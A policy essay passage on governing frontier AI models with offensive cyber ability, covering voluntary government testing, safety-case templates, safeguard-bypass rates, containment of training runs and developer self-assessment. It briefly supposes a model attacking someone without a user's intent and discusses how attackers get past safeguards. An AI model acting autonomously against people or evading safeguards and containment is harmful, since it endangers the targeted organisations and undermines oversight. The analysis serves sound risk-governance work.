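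A second argument is that developers are more open when they don't expect punishment. They already give CAISI models without safeguards, and a company that feared a fine might share as little as the law allowed. The export controls on Fable 5 weaken this argument because they followed a report from Amazon, which the government regarded as a trusted partner. Developers now know that evidence shared with officials can lead to a suspension even without a licensing law. A clear law that limited how officials could use test results might encourage more openness than an informal promise.

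Trump's own concern was innovation. Voluntary testing places no burden on a small developer that stays out, and a fixed waiting period could help foreign competitors. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension similarly complained that it gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. But voluntary review could also harm smaller companies. Nolan reports that they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, which open-weight developers have no clear way to get. She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, calling the process a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly finds that the order, though voluntary in form, creates substantial institutions for reviewing models.

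The most obvious weakness of a voluntary system is that developers can opt out, and those with alarming results have the most to lose from sharing them. All five leading US developers take part in CAISI's tests, so this is less of a concern for the models most likely to be dangerous today. Next year, however, more companies will probably be able to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and some of them may not volunteer for testing.

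A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between testing more models and getting more help from developers. Suppose ten new models have serious faults spread evenly among them. In a voluntary system, developers submit eight models, and testers find 60% of the faults in those, or 48% of the total. In a compulsory system, testers see all ten but get less help and find 45%, so the voluntary system does slightly better. But if the two missing models contain half of all the faults, the voluntary system finds only 30%.

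The example holds only if developers fix what testers find, and nobody can make them do so in a voluntary system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a law that would put civilian officials in charge of oversight. Developers still have reasons to act on a private warning, since ignoring it could lose them government contracts, damage their reputation and perhaps limit their access to foreign customers. These pressures are probably strong when the fault is clear and easy to fix, but much less reliable when officials and developers disagree about the risk, or when a fix would delay a model while the developer is losing customers to a competitor.

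## What a release decision needs to know

Developers and officials can gather a lot of evidence about a model and still disagree about releasing it, because they have no agreed way to get from the evidence to a decision. A safety case is one way to set out the reasoning between the two. In 2024, researchers published a safety case template for offensive cyber capability, which a developer could use to argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous. That argument no longer works for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over a hardened network. Its developer has to argue instead that releasing it would add little harm because of safeguards, restricted access or the models already available. Other organisations hold much of the evidence for this.

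### The 2024 template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe an "inability" argument, which claims that a model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Nobody can directly test a claim as broad as "this model is safe to release", so they divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test:

1. **Objective.** Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
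2. **Risk models.** The developer lists the ways harm could happen, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges. The pass mark depends on how well people at different skill levels do without the model. The claim fails if the model raises a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
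4. **Test settings.** The model attempts the tasks as an agent by itself, as an agent with some human supervision, or as an assistant to human users.
5. **Results.** The model stays below the pass mark in every setting, and the testers tried hard enough to draw out its ability.

If the claims in steps 2 to 5 hold and the model fails the tasks, the developer can conclude that it can't enable the attack and that the risk is therefore acceptable. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

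They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer could overlook a risk model. Testers may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. A hostile state may have better data than the testers had for training the model further. A developer can partly allow for this last problem by setting the pass mark well below the level it considers dangerous.

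Nobody can write a test in advance for new kinds of attack, so the template relies instead on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and that commercial pressure discourages withdrawing a model. The emergency plan would not work for an open-weight model.

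The template treats each claim as either true or false, though it suggests that later versions could use probabilities. This would make a large difference. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as 50%. The model might still be safe if one claim were false, but the safety case would no longer show that it is.

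The template also measures uplift mainly as an increase in skill, so it could miss a model that lets skilled criminals attack ten times as many companies. It assumes that someone else has already weighed the benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable, so even a perfect safety case would not settle how much risk the public should accept in exchange for better defensive tools.

### From release decisions to training

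*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case concerns a system's use "in a given context". The same model could therefore have a good safety case for use by vetted defenders but none for open-weight release.

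Goemans and colleagues expected safety cases to become useful for decisions about training too. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers document their safety reasoning before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes the argument harder to complete than one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

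A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The training team explains how it will teach the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the team's argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that could invalidate the team's argument, such as a new vulnerability, they must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

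The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. They also concern what a model might do by itself, while the 2024 template concerns what an attacker might do with it. A developer needs arguments about both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, comes closer to combining them. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow its releases.

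### The template applied to GPT-6.2 Astra

The Zero Energy result shows where an inability argument fails. Suppose a developer had to argue that GPT-6.2 Astra could not help a technical non-expert take over a company's hardened network, and chose that range as its proxy task.

| Step | Claim the developer would need | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot enable this attack | No longer supported, because the claim about results is false |
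| Proxy task | Success on the range is a good guide to success in a real attack | Partly true; the range was a single network with no security team |
| Test setting | The test drew out the model's full ability | Probably false; AISI expected more effort to improve the results |
| Result | The model stayed below the pass mark | False; it solved the range in all 12 runs |

The claim about results fails under any sensible pass mark. An inability argument requires testing without safeguards, and AISI had switched them off, so the developer cannot blame the test conditions for the failure. Incomplete elicitation would not help the developer either, because it would mean the model can do even more than the tests showed.

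The range may have been too easy, because a real security team might have caught the model. But this supports only a much narrower claim by the developer, that the model cannot take over a hardened network that people are watching closely. Many organisations have no security team, and the template starts with the easiest targets. AISI did not test the model with human novices, but the model needed no hints, so a novice would probably need little more than access and a goal.

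The inability argument has therefore failed for this model, though that doesn't prove releasing it would cause unacceptable harm. The developer has three main alternatives to that argument, and each needs different evidence.

**Safeguards.** The developer can argue that safeguards will keep attackers from using the model's hacking ability. To support this, it needs results from skilled testers who attack the finished product for a long time and change their methods as they learn. It also needs to know how fast it can repair a bypass. If new bypasses appeared at random every 20 days on average, testers would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 60 days. At that rate, if the developer took six days to notice and repair each one, attackers would have a working bypass about 26% of the time. Taking one day instead would cut this to about 5%. The developer must also show that it can stop people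 from stealing the model, since a thief could run it without the safeguards.

If a developer limits access to dangerous abilities to vetted users, it needs evidence about how it vets them, how well they protect their accounts, and whether it would notice a stolen account. The risk also grows with the number of users. If 200 organisations each had an independent 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one would do so in a year would be 63%. At 0.1% each, it would be 18%. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, so the security of its ordinary members could matter more than that of its best-known ones.

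The developer can argue that the **marginal risk is low** because attackers already have another model that is just as useful. To support this, it would need independent comparisons of complete attacks, including their cost, and proof that attackers can use the other model. No open-weight model has solved a hardened range in a published test, so OpenAI cannot yet make this argument for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could point out that GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and solved the same range. But at the median cost of a run, the same budget buys about 2.6 times as many runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, and attackers would have to get past safeguards to use either model.

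None of these arguments fully covers a model that attacks someone when no user intends harm. For this case, Goemans and colleagues describe a "trustworthiness" argument, which is that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do harm. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour in training, tests and internal use. A developer that releases a model widely therefore needs this argument as well as at least one of the three substitutes.

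### The information a developer needs

These arguments depend on six kinds of information. One is elicitation effort, which shows how far the model's real ability might exceed its test results. The other five help estimate how many attacks people will attempt with the model, how many will succeed, how much damage they will do, and how much of that damage would have happened anyway.

| Information | Who holds it | How fast it goes out of date | Whether it is safe to share |
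|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | The developer and outside testers | Within months, or sooner if better agent software appears | Budgets, numbers of attempts and scores: yes. The most effective attack tools and prompts: only with trusted testers |
| Plausible attackers | Intelligence agencies, police, security companies and insurers | Tools change within weeks; motives may last for years | General patterns: yes. Secret sources and active investigations: no |
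| Safeguard strength under sustained attack | The developer, hired testers and government testers | Overnight, if someone finds a new bypass | Hours of testing and success rates: yes. Working bypasses: only with those who can repair them |
| Rival models available | Anyone, for open-weight models; rival developers and some governments, for unreleased ones | With the next important release | Tests of public models: mostly yes. Unreleased models: only in confidence |
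| Readiness of defenders | Software makers, volunteer maintainers, network owners and national cyber agencies | Repairs can change it daily; old systems can remain for years | Repair rates and totals: yes. Unrepaired flaws: only with those who can fix them |
| Misuse after release | The developer, for its own service; victims and investigators, for other attacks | Within weeks, as attackers change their methods | Counts and technical traces: usually. Private data about users and victims: no |

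A developer knows a lot about elicitation and safeguards but much less about attackers and defenders. An electricity company knows which of its control systems are too old to repair, but it probably doesn't know that a model due for release next month is good at attacking them. Governments could combine what developers and companies like this know, which is a good reason to give them access to models before release.

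Information can still be useful for a release decision when much of the dangerous detail stays private. A developer needs to know whether 5% or 60% of hospitals have repaired a flaw, but not which ones, and a national cyber agency could publish that figure without naming any hospitals. Outsiders could also learn a lot about a model's safeguards from the number of hours testers spent trying to get past them and the share of attempts that succeeded, even if nobody published the successful method.

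Information about rival models can go out of date particularly fast. A developer that relied on Kimi K3's failure to write complete exploits in July 2026 would have had to revise its safety case within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Every safety case could therefore include a date for each piece of evidence and a deadline for rechecking it.

A developer can't measure misuse of a new model before people outside the company have used it. At first it has to rely on misuse records from earlier models, which may be misleading if the new model makes a different kind of attack possible. A restricted release to vetted defenders can provide some data, but they behave differently from the public, so little misuse in the first month is weak evidence of what would follow a general release.

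*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) helps explain why these gaps persist. It distinguishes problems where experts lack a consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people know what to do but haven't done it. Turning a test score into a probability of harm is a problem of the first kind. Much of the missing information about defenders is probably a problem of the third kind, because organisations could count their unrepaired systems today.

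In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. Anthropic, however, had published no such criteria for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI never quantified its criteria for Critical models. Without a fixed criterion, a developer can see the results first and then decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so many safety cases could fail at the template's second step.

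### Whether a developer can judge its own case

A developer that writes its own safety case has a strong reason to favour release, and one way it can do so is by choosing the tests. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of ten possible sets of tasks has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that it isn't. If the results are independent, a developer that ran all ten and reported only the most favourable would have a misleading pass 65% of the time, without falsifying anything.

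Time pressure can have a similar effect. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* covers the resignation of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He argued in October that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little time to be careful, and that AI developers should copy the overlapping protections of nuclear plants and airports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one person's view, but few people were better placed to see how such reports were produced.

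OpenAI's written dissents and vetoes partly address this objection, because a single doubtful leader can stop a training run. But the dissenter and all three leaders work for the company and face the same commercial pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He also worried that a list of known risks would leave out unknown ones. More vetoes would help with the commercial pressure but not much with unknown risks, because people can only object to dangers they have thought of.

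Outside assessors offer a better check. OpenAI signed agreements with four on 16 November, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Thezvi points out that this is less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The first assessments also focus on training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence about whether criminals can bypass a released model's safeguards.

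Developers will have to write much of any safety case because they know the most about their models, but outsiders could choose the proxy tasks before anyone sees the results and require the developer to report every test it ran. A public body could set the acceptable level of risk, which the 2024 template already leaves to someone other than the developer.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

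Waiting for better evidence can also delay action until it is too late. RAND's human trial took about as long as open-weight models have taken to catch up with the best closed ones. A developer that waited for such a trial before restricting a model might therefore get the results just as attackers obtained an equally capable open-weight model. Collecting evidence that safeguards work also takes time, during which defenders may go without a tool that could find their most serious flaws.

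The developer can avoid part of this problem by choosing a temporary, reversible measure. It could run automated tests in the first few days, give the model to a small group of defenders, and start slower studies while access remains limited. During its August pause, OpenAI similarly used smaller training runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

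Developers also have to decide whether to restart training when their evidence is incomplete. After a later pause, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. If those vulnerabilities already existed on 1 October, the company restarted with weaker protection than it believed it had. Continued testing was still useful because it found the vulnerabilities while OpenAI could repair them.

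A temporary restriction needs an end date or a condition for lifting it, because otherwise a lack of evidence could make it permanent. The developer could commit to widen access once outside testers have attacked the safeguards for a set period without finding a serious bypass, and to narrow it again if a confirmed break-in showed that the safeguards had failed. This approach does not work for an open-weight release, because the developer needs the evidence before releasing the weights.

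InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, have proposed a broader rule requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. Missing evidence would then be a reason to wait, and because the rule would apply to every developer, a cautious company would not lose customers to a careless one. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rule.

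OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could therefore miss a sudden improvement in hacking from further training, like GLM-5.3's. A developer would still need to test hacking ability directly, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model's training or tools.
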